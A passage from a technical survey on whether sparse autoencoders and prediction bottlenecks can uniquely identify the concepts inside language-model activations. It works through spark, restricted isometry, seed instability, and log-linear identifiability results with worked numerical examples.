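Suppose a code has two entries, and only one may be active at a time. The sum-and-difference remixing turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, −1). Both results have two active entries, which breaks the rule, so the remixed code can now be distinguished from the original.

Suppose an invertible linear remixing of n features turns every code with at most k active entries into another such code, for some k smaller than n. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the remixing can only reorder and rescale the features. Sparsity therefore rules out other linear remixings in dictionary learning, as non-Gaussianity does in linear ICA.

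This result assumes as many features as dimensions. An SAE has more features than dimensions, so one activation can have several sparse codes even if the dictionary is known and correct.

### When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. If only one entry of the code may be active, the dictionary can represent only points on three lines, and each of these points has exactly one code. Allowing two active entries lets the dictionary represent the whole plane, but the codes are no longer unique.

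| Point | Entries for e₁, e₂, d | Active entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0, 1.41) | 2 | 2.41 |
| (2, 1) | (0, −1, 2.83) | 2 | 3.83 |

For (1, 1), we could pick the code with fewer active entries. That doesn't work for (2, 1), because all three codes have two active entries. With the ReLU penalty, we would choose the code with the smallest sum, but that code isn't guaranteed to be the one that generated the point.

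The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Here the spark is 3, since any two of the directions are independent but the three together are not. Codes with at most k active entries are unique if the spark is greater than 2k. To see why, suppose two such codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Any 2k columns are independent because the spark is greater than 2k, so z − z′ must be zero. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* uses the same condition in biology to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

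In the plane, k = 1 passes the test (3 > 2) and k = 2 fails it (3 < 4). In 768 dimensions, 4,096 random directions almost always have a spark of 769, far above the 80 it must exceed for codes with 40 active entries. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, and the spark doesn't account for reconstruction error. Two directions 5 degrees apart are linearly independent, yet swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction by only 0.09, which is often less than the reconstruction error of a real SAE.

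The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) handles errors. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so any few columns must be nearly perpendicular. Suppose the property holds for vectors with 2k non-zero entries, and two codes z and z′ each reconstruct an activation to within ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, which gives ‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ). For two directions at 60 degrees, δ is 0.5 and the codes can differ by at most 2.8ε. At 5 degrees, δ is 0.996 and the bound is 32ε. For the three directions in the plane, δ is 1 and there is no bound at all.

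### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to find the dictionary and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer show that sparsity can make both unique. Suppose the data come from a dictionary that makes codes with k active entries unique, and include enough varied examples of such codes. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data perfectly, again with at most k active entries per code, matches the original up to order and scale. Perfect reconstruction would then determine the codes up to the same reordering and rescaling, which it can't do for a plain autoencoder.

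The proof is short for k = 1. Let the data contain each true direction d_i once. The other dictionary must reconstruct d_i with only one active entry, so it must have a direction d′_j that is a multiple of d_i. Two different true directions can't share a d′_j, because they would be multiples of each other and the spark condition would fail. So the directions of the two dictionaries pair off one to one.

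For larger k, the theorem requires examples of every combination of k features. One version uses k + 1 random examples of each combination. With 10 features and two active, that is 3 × 45 = 135 examples. With 4,096 features and 40 active, it is about 10⁹⁸. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, but no text corpus will meet the conditions of a theorem of this kind as stated.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes, however, that reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Suppose every biography that mentions a law degree also mentions admission to the bar, and vice versa. The data then contain the two directions only in combination. Any other two directions in the same plane reconstruct these biographies equally well with two active entries, so the SAE can at best identify the pair as a block.

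### Features that merge and split

Sparsity can also favour the wrong features when the true ones do vary separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger SAE could be sparser by learning nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and using only one at a time.

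The income example has the same weakness. Every biography has some gender and some occupation level, so neither concept is ever "off", and an SAE would have to represent them by on-off features: female, male, low, medium, high. Two of the five are active for each biography. If the directions are perpendicular, the ReLU penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. With six features, one for each combination of gender and occupation level, a single feature with coefficient √2 = 1.41 gives the same reconstruction. One extra dictionary entry thus buys a lower penalty, and every feature now mixes gender with occupation. (Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't exclude this, because the alternative has a bigger dictionary and because on-off coefficients lack the variety that the theorem needs.)

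To look for such combinations in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 dictionary directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the parts probably don't fully account for many features. Since the meta-SAE is itself an SAE, its parts needn't be basic units either.

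Increasing the dictionary size can also cause *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Earlier work found, for example, that a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. To distinguish split features from those that capture new information, Leask and colleagues added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, while others improved it because they captured something the smaller SAE had missed. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible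 features.

A related failure, *feature absorption*, matters to anyone using a feature as a detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature has absorbed part of its direction. If a "female lawyer" feature absorbed the "female" feature in the same way, an auditor who relied on the "female" feature would miss the female lawyers.

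### Runs that learn different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The share of shared features was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B.

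Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while a larger dictionary reduced it. SAEs were more stable with ReLU as σ than with TopK. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

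Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima. This problem differs from non-identifiability because an objective could have a unique optimum that no run reaches. An analyst with two different dictionaries can't easily tell which problem made them differ.

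### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes could differ even if every run returned the same dictionary. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative with the same guaranteed accuracy and sparsity but, for some inputs, a different set of active features.

For an example with two active entries, let the dictionary contain e₁, e₂ and two tilted directions, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), each scaled to length one. The point (1, 1) is e₁ + e₂, but it is also about 0.745 times the sum of the two tilted directions. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly using two features, yet they share no features.

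This is an existence proof with a rather extreme dictionary, since all K directions lie in a subspace of only k dimensions. An SAE that reconstructs language-model activations reasonably well wouldn't have such a dictionary. But smaller groups of overlapping directions could cause the same ambiguity locally, and comparing dictionaries alone wouldn't reveal it.

To guarantee stable codes, Nelson and colleagues relax the RIP. The full property concerns every possible combination of features, which is far too many to check. Their *approximate* RIP covers only combinations that occur, namely the union of the supports of any two observed inputs. They prove that two SAEs agree approximately, in both dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the features, if

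- both satisfy the approximate RIP;
- both have a small reconstruction error on essentially every input;
- for every feature, some pair of observed supports has only that feature in common;
- the coefficients within each support vary enough.

The disagreement shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. The proof treats each support as a flat patch in activation space. The isometry condition keeps different patches at an angle to each other, so if both SAEs reconstruct well, each patch of one must nearly coincide with a patch of the other. Now take the supports {lawyer, London} and {lawyer, formal prose}. Their patches meet only along the lawyer direction. The matching patches in the other SAE must also meet along a single line, and that line is its lawyer direction. Varied co-occurrence thus isolates single features, much as it does in classical dictionary learning. (While formalising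 the argument in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about the coefficients was too weak, and repaired it.)

For 40 active features and activations of length one, the error condition requires a squared error well below 0.001 on every input, even with a perfectly conditioned dictionary. The lowest average error in the paper's language-model experiments was 0.148. So the theorem shows which properties should help, but its guarantee doesn't cover any of the SAEs trained on a language model in those experiments.

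### Three changes to the architecture

Nelson and colleagues added three changes, one after another, to a standard TopK SAE:

1. AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, so entries can be negative. A standard SAE often needs two features that point in opposite directions to do the work of one.
2. A penalty for violations of the approximate RIP takes the 2k features with the largest scores for an input and pushes their directions towards being perpendicular. AbsTopK with this penalty is the "identifiable SAE", or iSAE.
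3. A multistep encoder revises the code five times instead of computing it in one pass. The resulting model is called iSAE-ME.

One encoding pass may not be enough, as the example in the plane shows. An encoder that only takes the dot products of (1, 1) with e₁, e₂ and the diagonal gets scores of 1, 1 and 1.41. If it keeps the top two, it adds the diagonal to e₁ or e₂ and reconstructs (2, 1) or (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). A later step can subtract the part that the diagonal already accounts for.

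The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, without noise. The real data were activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. All SAEs had 4,096 features, 40 of them active. The "overlap" in the table is the number of features active in both of two runs for the same input, divided by the number active in either.

| Variant | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap |
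|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the overlap rises from 0.113 to 0.997, or from about 8 shared features out of 40 to nearly all. The first and last changes account for the whole gain. Part of the gain comes from a poor starting point, because the synthetic coefficients could be negative and standard TopK can't represent a negative coefficient with a single direction.

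The AbsTopK row also shows that two runs can learn similar dictionaries but produce different codes. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the overlap of the codes' supports was only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and ran a classical search algorithm on the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

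The pattern doesn't carry over to the language model, where iSAE-ME has the lowest reconstruction error, 0.148, but an overlap of 0.375, slightly below the standard SAE's 0.398. Plain AbsTopK is the most stable variant, with about 31 of 40 features shared between runs, even though it reconstructs worse than TopK. The isometry penalty lowered overlap on Pythia-160M but raised it from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2, an image model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes most of the remaining instability, and that the SAEs may also be too small for the data. It's also possible that real activations aren't sparse sums of any fixed set of directions, in which case there would be no correct dictionary for the runs to converge on.

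### Stable features can still be wrong

All these overlaps measure statistical rather than structural identifiability. Even for the synthetic data, the scores compare runs with each other rather than with the directions that generated the data, although an error of 0.001 suggests that iSAE-ME came close to those directions too.

We have no such reassurance for language models. Suppose every run on the income biographies returned the same six features, one for each combination of gender and occupation level. The overlap would be a perfect 1, but no feature would represent gender alone. Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" and don't claim that an SAE that satisfies their condition recovers the truth, or that it stays stable on data unlike its training data.

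Instability across seeds is more informative than stability, though it isn't conclusive. Two dictionaries can both describe the activations accurately, one with a "lawyer" feature and the other with "male lawyer" and "female lawyer", but they can't both be the correct list of the variables the model uses. They also lead to different experiments because, as Squires and Ravikumar point out, the same change to a concept becomes a different change to the activations when a different seed produces a different concept extractor.

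### The case for SAEs

SAEs need no labels, so they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. They also scale to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of their features make sense to people. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the features of their SAEs, then tested each description on equal numbers of texts that did and did not activate the feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than as a list of the features "truly used" by the model. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

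That defence seems fair for exploration and for tasks where a researcher can check the result. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, all four variants detected concepts chosen in advance almost equally well, with accuracies from 0.906 to 0.909, although their stability differed greatly. If labels are available and some feature in this run tracks the label, it matters little that another run would have divided the space differently. Barez and colleagues still recommend supervised methods when the concept of interest is known, and SAEs for discovering which concepts are present.

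Another option is to change the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes the model and the SAE together and forces the dictionary directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique code, but the analyst is studying an altered model.

Even a unique and correct dictionary would not be enough to identify mediating concepts. Like plain reconstruction, the SAE objective does not include the behaviour class, so the SAE may drop a property that matters to the answer. It also produces thousands of features without identifying the ones the answer depends on. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend testing features by intervention to see whether removing a feature removes the corresponding behaviour, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether it has other effects.

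## What predicting behaviour through a bottleneck identifies

A prediction objective, unlike reconstruction, uses the behaviour class. For each text x, an encoder turns the activations g(x) into a short code ẑ = τ(g(x)), and a log-linear predictor turns the code into a probability for each class:

q(c | x) = exp(u_c·ẑ) / Σ_j exp(u_j·ẑ)

Here u_c is a vector of learned weights for class c, and u_c·ẑ is the score of that class. Dividing by the sum over all classes makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(c | x) for the observed classes.

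If the true behaviour depends on the concepts in the same log-linear way, every optimal code is an affine function of the concepts. This is a much stronger guarantee than reconstruction gives, but each dimension of the code can still mix several concepts.

### From equal probabilities to an affine code

Suppose there are d concepts, the code has d dimensions, and the true class probabilities are

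p(c | z) = exp(w_c·z) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z).

Suppose also that the activations determine the concepts, so that some encoder can output z. The cross-entropy is a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only if they agree. An encoder that outputs z, with u_c = w_c, brings the divergence to zero, so every other optimal solution must do so too. Setting p equal to q and taking logarithms gives, for every text and class,

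u_c·ẑ − log N̂(x) = w_c·z − log N(x),

where N̂(x) and N(x) are the sums in the two denominators.

It's tempting to treat the two log terms as a constant and solve for ẑ, which is what Goyal and colleagues do in the last step of their proof. But both terms depend on the text, so the result wouldn't be affine. The fix is to pick a reference class, 0, and subtract its equation from the others. The log terms are the same for every class, so they cancel:

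(u_c − u_0)·ẑ = (w_c − w_0)·z.

Now stack d of these equations. Let the rows of L be the true weight differences w_c − w_0 and the rows of L̂ the learned ones, so that L̂ẑ = Lz. If L is invertible and the data contain values of z in all d directions, L̂ must be invertible as well, since otherwise L̂ẑ couldn't cover d directions. Therefore

ẑ = L̂⁻¹Lz = Az,

with an invertible matrix A. If the classes also have constant terms in their scores, the subtraction leaves a constant shift and ẑ = Az + b.

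The proof doesn't use the distribution of the concepts, so gender and occupation level may be correlated, as long as one doesn't determine the other. Independent component analysis, by contrast, requires the concepts to be independent. The proof also doesn't restrict how the activations mix the concepts. Only the predictor has to be linear. If it were a deep network, any invertible recombination of the concepts would again be optimal.

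The log-linear form also determines what counts as a concept. If the log-odds between two classes depend on the square of a person's seniority, ẑ is affine in that square, not in seniority itself. If the effect of gender on the log-odds differs between occupations, the product of gender and occupation level counts as an extra coordinate of z.

### How many classes it takes

The matrix L needs d independent rows, and each row is a difference between two classes, so d concepts need at least d + 1 classes. With only "yes" and "no", the predictor has to match a single number, the log-odds of "yes", and only one combination of the concepts affects that number. The income example has two concepts and four classes, one more than the minimum.

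More classes don't help if the differences between their weights point in the same direction. With three classes weighted (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second and third differ from the first by (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the predictions depend only on the sum z₁ + z₂.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, state the condition in terms of the rank of a matrix. They subtract the average weight vector from each w_c, put the results in the rows of a matrix, and call its rank the effective dimension. The subtraction is necessary because a concept can have large weights but no effect on the probabilities. If two classes have weights (5, 0) and (5, 1), the matrix has rank 2 without the subtraction, but the first concept adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't affect the probabilities. With the subtraction, the rows are (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the rank is 1.

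### A rotated code that predicts equally well

Suppose there are two concepts and three classes, with weights w₀ = (0, 0), w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). There are enough classes and L is the identity matrix, so this is about the most favourable case in this setting. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives ẑ = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2), and rotating the weights with it gives u₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and u₂ = (−0.71, 0.71).

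| True concepts z | Rotated code ẑ | Scores from either code | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

The two codes give identical predictions, so no amount of data on the behaviour can favour one over the other. A penalty on the size of the codes or the predictor's weights doesn't distinguish them either, because a rotation preserves lengths. Hong (2026) likewise proves, in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, that multiplying a language model's hidden state by any invertible matrix, and its output weights by the inverse, leaves every token probability unchanged.

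### From two learned models to the true concepts

The argument became well known in a version that does not assume true concepts. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) compares two trained models that assign the same probabilities to every class. If the classes are varied enough, the same cancellation shows that the models' representations are linear functions of each other. This agreement between runs is called statistical identifiability. The result covers a wide family of models, including image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2.

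Roeder and colleagues checked the result on a simulated problem with 18 classes and a two-dimensional code. After about 4,000 training steps, the best linear maps closely aligned two separately trained codes. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2. The last-layer representations, which feed the log-linear predictor, were much more linearly related across models than those of three earlier layers. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the four models have different widths and don't predict identical probabilities.

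It's unclear how well the guarantee holds for models that agree only approximately. Suppose a class has a true probability of 0.001 and the predictor gives it 0.0001. In a two-class problem this adds only 0.0014 to the cross-entropy, but it shifts the log-odds, which the proof uses, by 2.3. A model can therefore have near-optimal loss while its code is noticeably distorted, especially where the evidence comes from rare classes.

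Agreement between the two models in the proof shows that one is correct only if the other is the process that produced the labels. Goyal and colleagues credit this step for supervised learning to *Towards Efficient Representation Identification in Supervised Learning* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) gives a model of the data from which the log-linear form follows. Each class has a centre v_c on a sphere, and the latent variables of its examples cluster around that centre with density proportional to exp(α v_c·z), where α sets how tight the cluster is. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(c | z) ∝ exp(α v_c·z), which is log-linear with w_c = αv_c. Ordinary classification then recovers the latent variables up to a linear map.

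That derivation suits data in which the class comes first, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then draws one. With a language model's behaviour, the concepts produce the class, so there is no comparable reason to expect a log-linear form. Goyal and colleagues motivate the form by pointing out that a language model's token scores are linear in its final activations. But that does not make the scores linear in concepts such as gender or occupation level, and the classes being predicted are behaviours, not tokens.

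### When the code is too narrow

In practice nobody knows the number of mediating concepts in advance, so the width of the bottleneck is a guess. Zhou and Klindt work out what happens when the guess is wrong.

If the code's dimension is at least the effective dimension, every optimal encoder has the form ẑ = Az + ν(z), where Az is linear in z and ν(z) lies in directions that the predictor's weights map to zero. Because ν(z) doesn't affect the prediction, it can be any function of z, or noise. Extra width is therefore fairly harmless, provided the analyst discards those directions.

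If the code is too narrow, the optimal encoder is generally nonlinear. The proof supposes that a linear encoder is optimal and derives a contradiction:

1. A linear encoder with too few dimensions has a blind direction. It sends some line of different concept values to the same code, zero, for which the predicted probabilities are all equal.
2. At an optimum, the code for each single input must be the best available one, because otherwise a small local change to the encoder would lower the loss.
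3. The true probabilities vary along the blind direction. Zero can be the best code for all those inputs only if the predictor's weights are the same for every class.
4. But then the predictor outputs equal probabilities for every input, and even a weak linear encoder can do better.

A nonlinear encoder avoids the problem with a curved mapping that gives each input the best compromise available in the narrow space. The code then no longer has a fixed direction for each concept.

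Zhou and Klindt tested this with 64 classes and eight effective dimensions. They trained a linear encoder and a neural network with three hidden layers, using codes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions, three distributions of the latent variables and ten random seeds. The labels were the true class probabilities rather than single classes. Below eight dimensions, the neural network always matched the probabilities better than the linear encoder, but the gap shrank as the code widened. At eight and ten dimensions, both had a KL divergence close to zero. The experiment measured the quality of the predictions but not the shape of the code, so it confirms that a nonlinear encoder predicts better when the code has too few dimensions, but doesn't show how badly it distorts the concepts.

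The threshold suggests widening the bottleneck until the loss stops falling and taking that width as the effective dimension. This should work when the class probabilities are graded and there is plenty of data.

### Non-negative codes that cost energy

Linear recovery does not solve the rotation problem. Zhou and Klindt prove that single concepts can be recovered from a linear mixture in two ways, each requiring its own extra assumptions.

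The first applies to data in which the class is generated before the concepts. The concepts are non-negative and, within each class, independent with exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. The code has as many dimensions as there are concepts, and its entries are also non-negative. Among the codes that predict optimally and have a given total variance within classes, training must select the one with the least energy (average squared length). That code contains each concept in its own dimension, up to order and positive scaling.

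For example, suppose two concepts, z₁ and z₂, are both exponential with mean one, and therefore variance one. A dimension that carries z₁ alone has a mean square of 1 + 1 = 2. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its mean square is 1 + 2 = 3. Adding non-negative concepts raises the mean, which increases the energy.

However, energy alone doesn't exclude the 45-degree rotation, which pairs that high-energy dimension with a low-energy one, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, that has mean zero and a mean square of 1. The rotation's total energy is 4, the same as for the two pure concepts. The non-negativity condition excludes the rotation because the low-energy dimension is negative half the time.

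In the main experiment, with five concepts and 100 classes, all the codes were almost perfectly linear in the concepts. The codes moved towards one concept per dimension only when exponential concepts were combined with a non-negative output, and they did so slowly. Without weight decay (a penalty on large network weights, standing in for the energy condition), 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. With enough weight decay, all 10 did, with a median MCC of 0.987.

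Zhou and Klindt then broke the assumptions one at a time, starting from a setup with an MCC of 0.994:

| Change | MCC |
|---|---|
| Concepts correlated at 0.5 within classes | 0.968 |
| Code allowed to be negative | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential concepts | 0.668 |
| Sign of each concept flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Sign of each concept flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

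The second row is surprising because the proof needs non-negative codes. Some mechanism besides the proved one probably also pushes training towards single concepts here. The last two rows matter more for language models because many concepts have no natural zero from which they only increase. Sentiment, for instance, runs from negative to positive, and gender in the income example is a binary variable whose coding is arbitrary.

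### Sparse concepts behind a narrow measurement

The other route allows more concepts than effective dimensions. The behaviour depends on the vector z of n concepts only through a shorter vector of measurements, A\*z, where A\* is a fixed matrix. A linear decoder can't recover 16 concepts from eight measurements. But if at most k concepts are active at a time and the spark of A\* is greater than 2k, each possible z gives different measurements, by the same argument as for dictionaries in sparse autoencoders.

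Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained encoder also has this property. The linear part of the code is Az, and A has the same blind directions as A\*. So two sparse vectors that A\* maps to different points remain distinct in the code, and a sparse-coding algorithm given A can find the right one.

But an analyst doesn't know A and has to learn it from the codes. The experiment separates the two problems. It uses 16 concepts, eight effective dimensions, 64 classes with graded probabilities, and one, two or three active concepts. Supervised sparse decoding recovered the concepts almost perfectly at all three levels of sparsity, while an ordinary linear decoder explained only about half of the variance, as expected with eight measurements of 16 concepts. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which sees only the codes, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active concept, but its score fell notably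 with two and three.

The relevant figure for concept discovery is the 0.86, which was obtained under ideal conditions, where the log-linear form holds exactly and each code lies along one of only 16 directions. Dictionary learning theory allows perfect recovery under these conditions, so the shortfall presumably comes from the algorithm. This approach can't be used in this form for the income example, because its two concepts are never inactive.

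Zhou and Klindt also looked for evidence of the theory in real networks. If training tends to isolate true concepts in single neurons, then neurons with a clear meaning should have close counterparts in other networks. Neurons with higher interpretability scores did have better matches, for all 12 directed pairs of four image models and more weakly for three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive (0.158 and 0.135) but not statistically significant. The pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if, for example, strong and frequent signals were easier to interpret and to match.

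### Labels without uncertainty

The affine proof requires class probabilities strictly between zero and one. In the income example, gender and occupation level determine the class, so the correct class has probability 1 and infinite log-odds against the others, which no finite weights can produce. Cross-entropy training can approach these probabilities by scaling up the weights, but it never reaches an optimum to which the theorem could apply.

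The guarantee fails in this case, which we can show by comparing two codes that use the same predictor. Gender is −1 (female) or 1 (male), and occupation level is −1, 0 or 1. The predictor's scores are 2ẑ₂ for class A, −2ẑ₂ for class D, ẑ₁ for class B and −ẑ₁ for class C.

| Person | Faithful code | Probability of the right class | Collapsed code | Probability of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
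| Male accountant | (1, 0) | 0.53 | (1, 0) | 0.53 |
| Female accountant | (−1, 0) | 0.53 | (−1, 0) | 0.53 |
| Male lawyer | (1, 1) | 0.70 | (0, 1) | 0.78 |
| Female lawyer | (−1, 1) | 0.70 | (0, 1) | 0.78 |

The collapsed code drops gender for lawyers and painters, because gender doesn't affect their class. This code has the lower loss here, and still does if training multiplies all the weights by the same factor. But it is not an affine function of the concepts, because changing gender from female to male moves the code by (2, 0) for accountants and not at all for lawyers.

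The procedure for finding the effective dimension also fails with hard labels. Any number of classes fits into a two-dimensional code, because an encoder can place them around a circle, with each class's weight vector pointing at it. The loss can then approach zero at a width of two, however many concepts are involved.

Using many classes can partly make up for this. The main test of non-negative codes used hard labels, assigning each input to the nearest of 100 prototypes, and the codes were still almost perfectly linear in the five concepts. One plausible reason is that 100 classes have many boundaries, so the code has much less freedom to be nonlinear than it does with four classes over six combinations of concepts.

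The theorem requires a behaviour with both graded probabilities and many classes. An analyst could avoid hard labels by using the model's own probability of "yes", which is graded, but this gives only two classes and so identifies only one combination of concepts.

### Next-token prediction

A language model's choice of the next token is such a behaviour. Its final layer is a log-linear predictor with tens of thousands of classes, far more than the number of dimensions in its activations. So the theory of Roeder and colleagues covers the language model, with its final activations g(x) as the code. The open question is what those activations are a linear function of.

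Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose an answer. In their model of text, discrete concepts z generate both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, and the context needn't reveal them with certainty. Good prediction then requires weighing the possible concept values by their probability given the context:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | x).

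Matching this to the log-linear output layer gives the main result,

g(x) ≈ A[log p(z = v | x)]_v + b,

where the vector in brackets has one entry for each joint value v of all the concepts. For gender and occupation level it has six entries, one for "female, low", one for "female, medium" and so on. The activations would thus be linear in the log-probabilities of the concept values given the text, and not in the values themselves.

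As before, the result needs a diversity condition on the tokens. With ℓ joint values, Liu and colleagues require an invertible ℓ × ℓ matrix in which each column is the difference between the concept distributions for two different tokens. This condition can't hold as stated, because the entries of each column sum to zero and ℓ such columns can't be linearly independent. Measuring every joint value against a reference value, as in the proof for behaviour classes, would fix this with ℓ − 1 columns. A more serious restriction is that the activations must have ℓ dimensions. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 joint values, which is more than the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

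*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of entries by giving each concept its own block of log-probabilities. Gender and occupation level then need 2 + 3 = 5 entries, and ten binary concepts need 20. This version requires that the output weights vary enough across tokens, that the context almost determines the concepts, and that replacing one next token with another hardly changes the distribution of the concepts.

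These conditions are in tension. As the context settles a concept's value, the log-probabilities of the rejected values approach minus infinity, while real activations stay finite. Hard labels cause the same problem. The last condition compensates by making the link between tokens and concepts ever weaker, which is an odd requirement for tokens such as "he" and "she". The formula is probably best read as describing typical, moderately uncertain contexts, but neither paper proves how accurate it is for them.

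### Tests on language models

In simulations with binary concepts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a linear classifier read the concepts from the learned code more accurately when more observed variables reflected them. For real models, they used word pairs that differ in one of 27 binary concepts, such as verb form or French versus German. For each concept, they computed the difference between the two words' activations and trained a linear classifier to tell the words apart. The theory implies that each classifier should respond to the difference for its own concept and not to those for the other 26, and they found roughly this in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

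The test is weak. A classifier trained on a set of pairs will respond to the difference between the members of each pair almost by construction. The lack of response to the other concepts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.04.

Even if the formula holds, A is unknown, so the analyst must still unmix a linear combination. Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) does this with a modified sparse autoencoder (SAE). In an ordinary SAE, a zero entry in the code means "absent". ConCA's entries represent log-probabilities, for which zero means certainty, so it applies the sparsity penalty to a smooth substitute for the exponential of the code, which represents the probabilities. It also replaces the encoder's usual nonlinear activation with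 a normalisation step.

Liu and colleagues (2026) trained ConCA and three kinds of SAE on activations from five language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared the learned features with log-probabilities estimated by supervised classifiers for the same 27 concepts. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA and mostly 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. Using these estimates as the standard favours ConCA, because they are linear functions of the activations. ConCA features are also linear, apart from the normalisation, while an SAE sets most of its features to zero on any given text.

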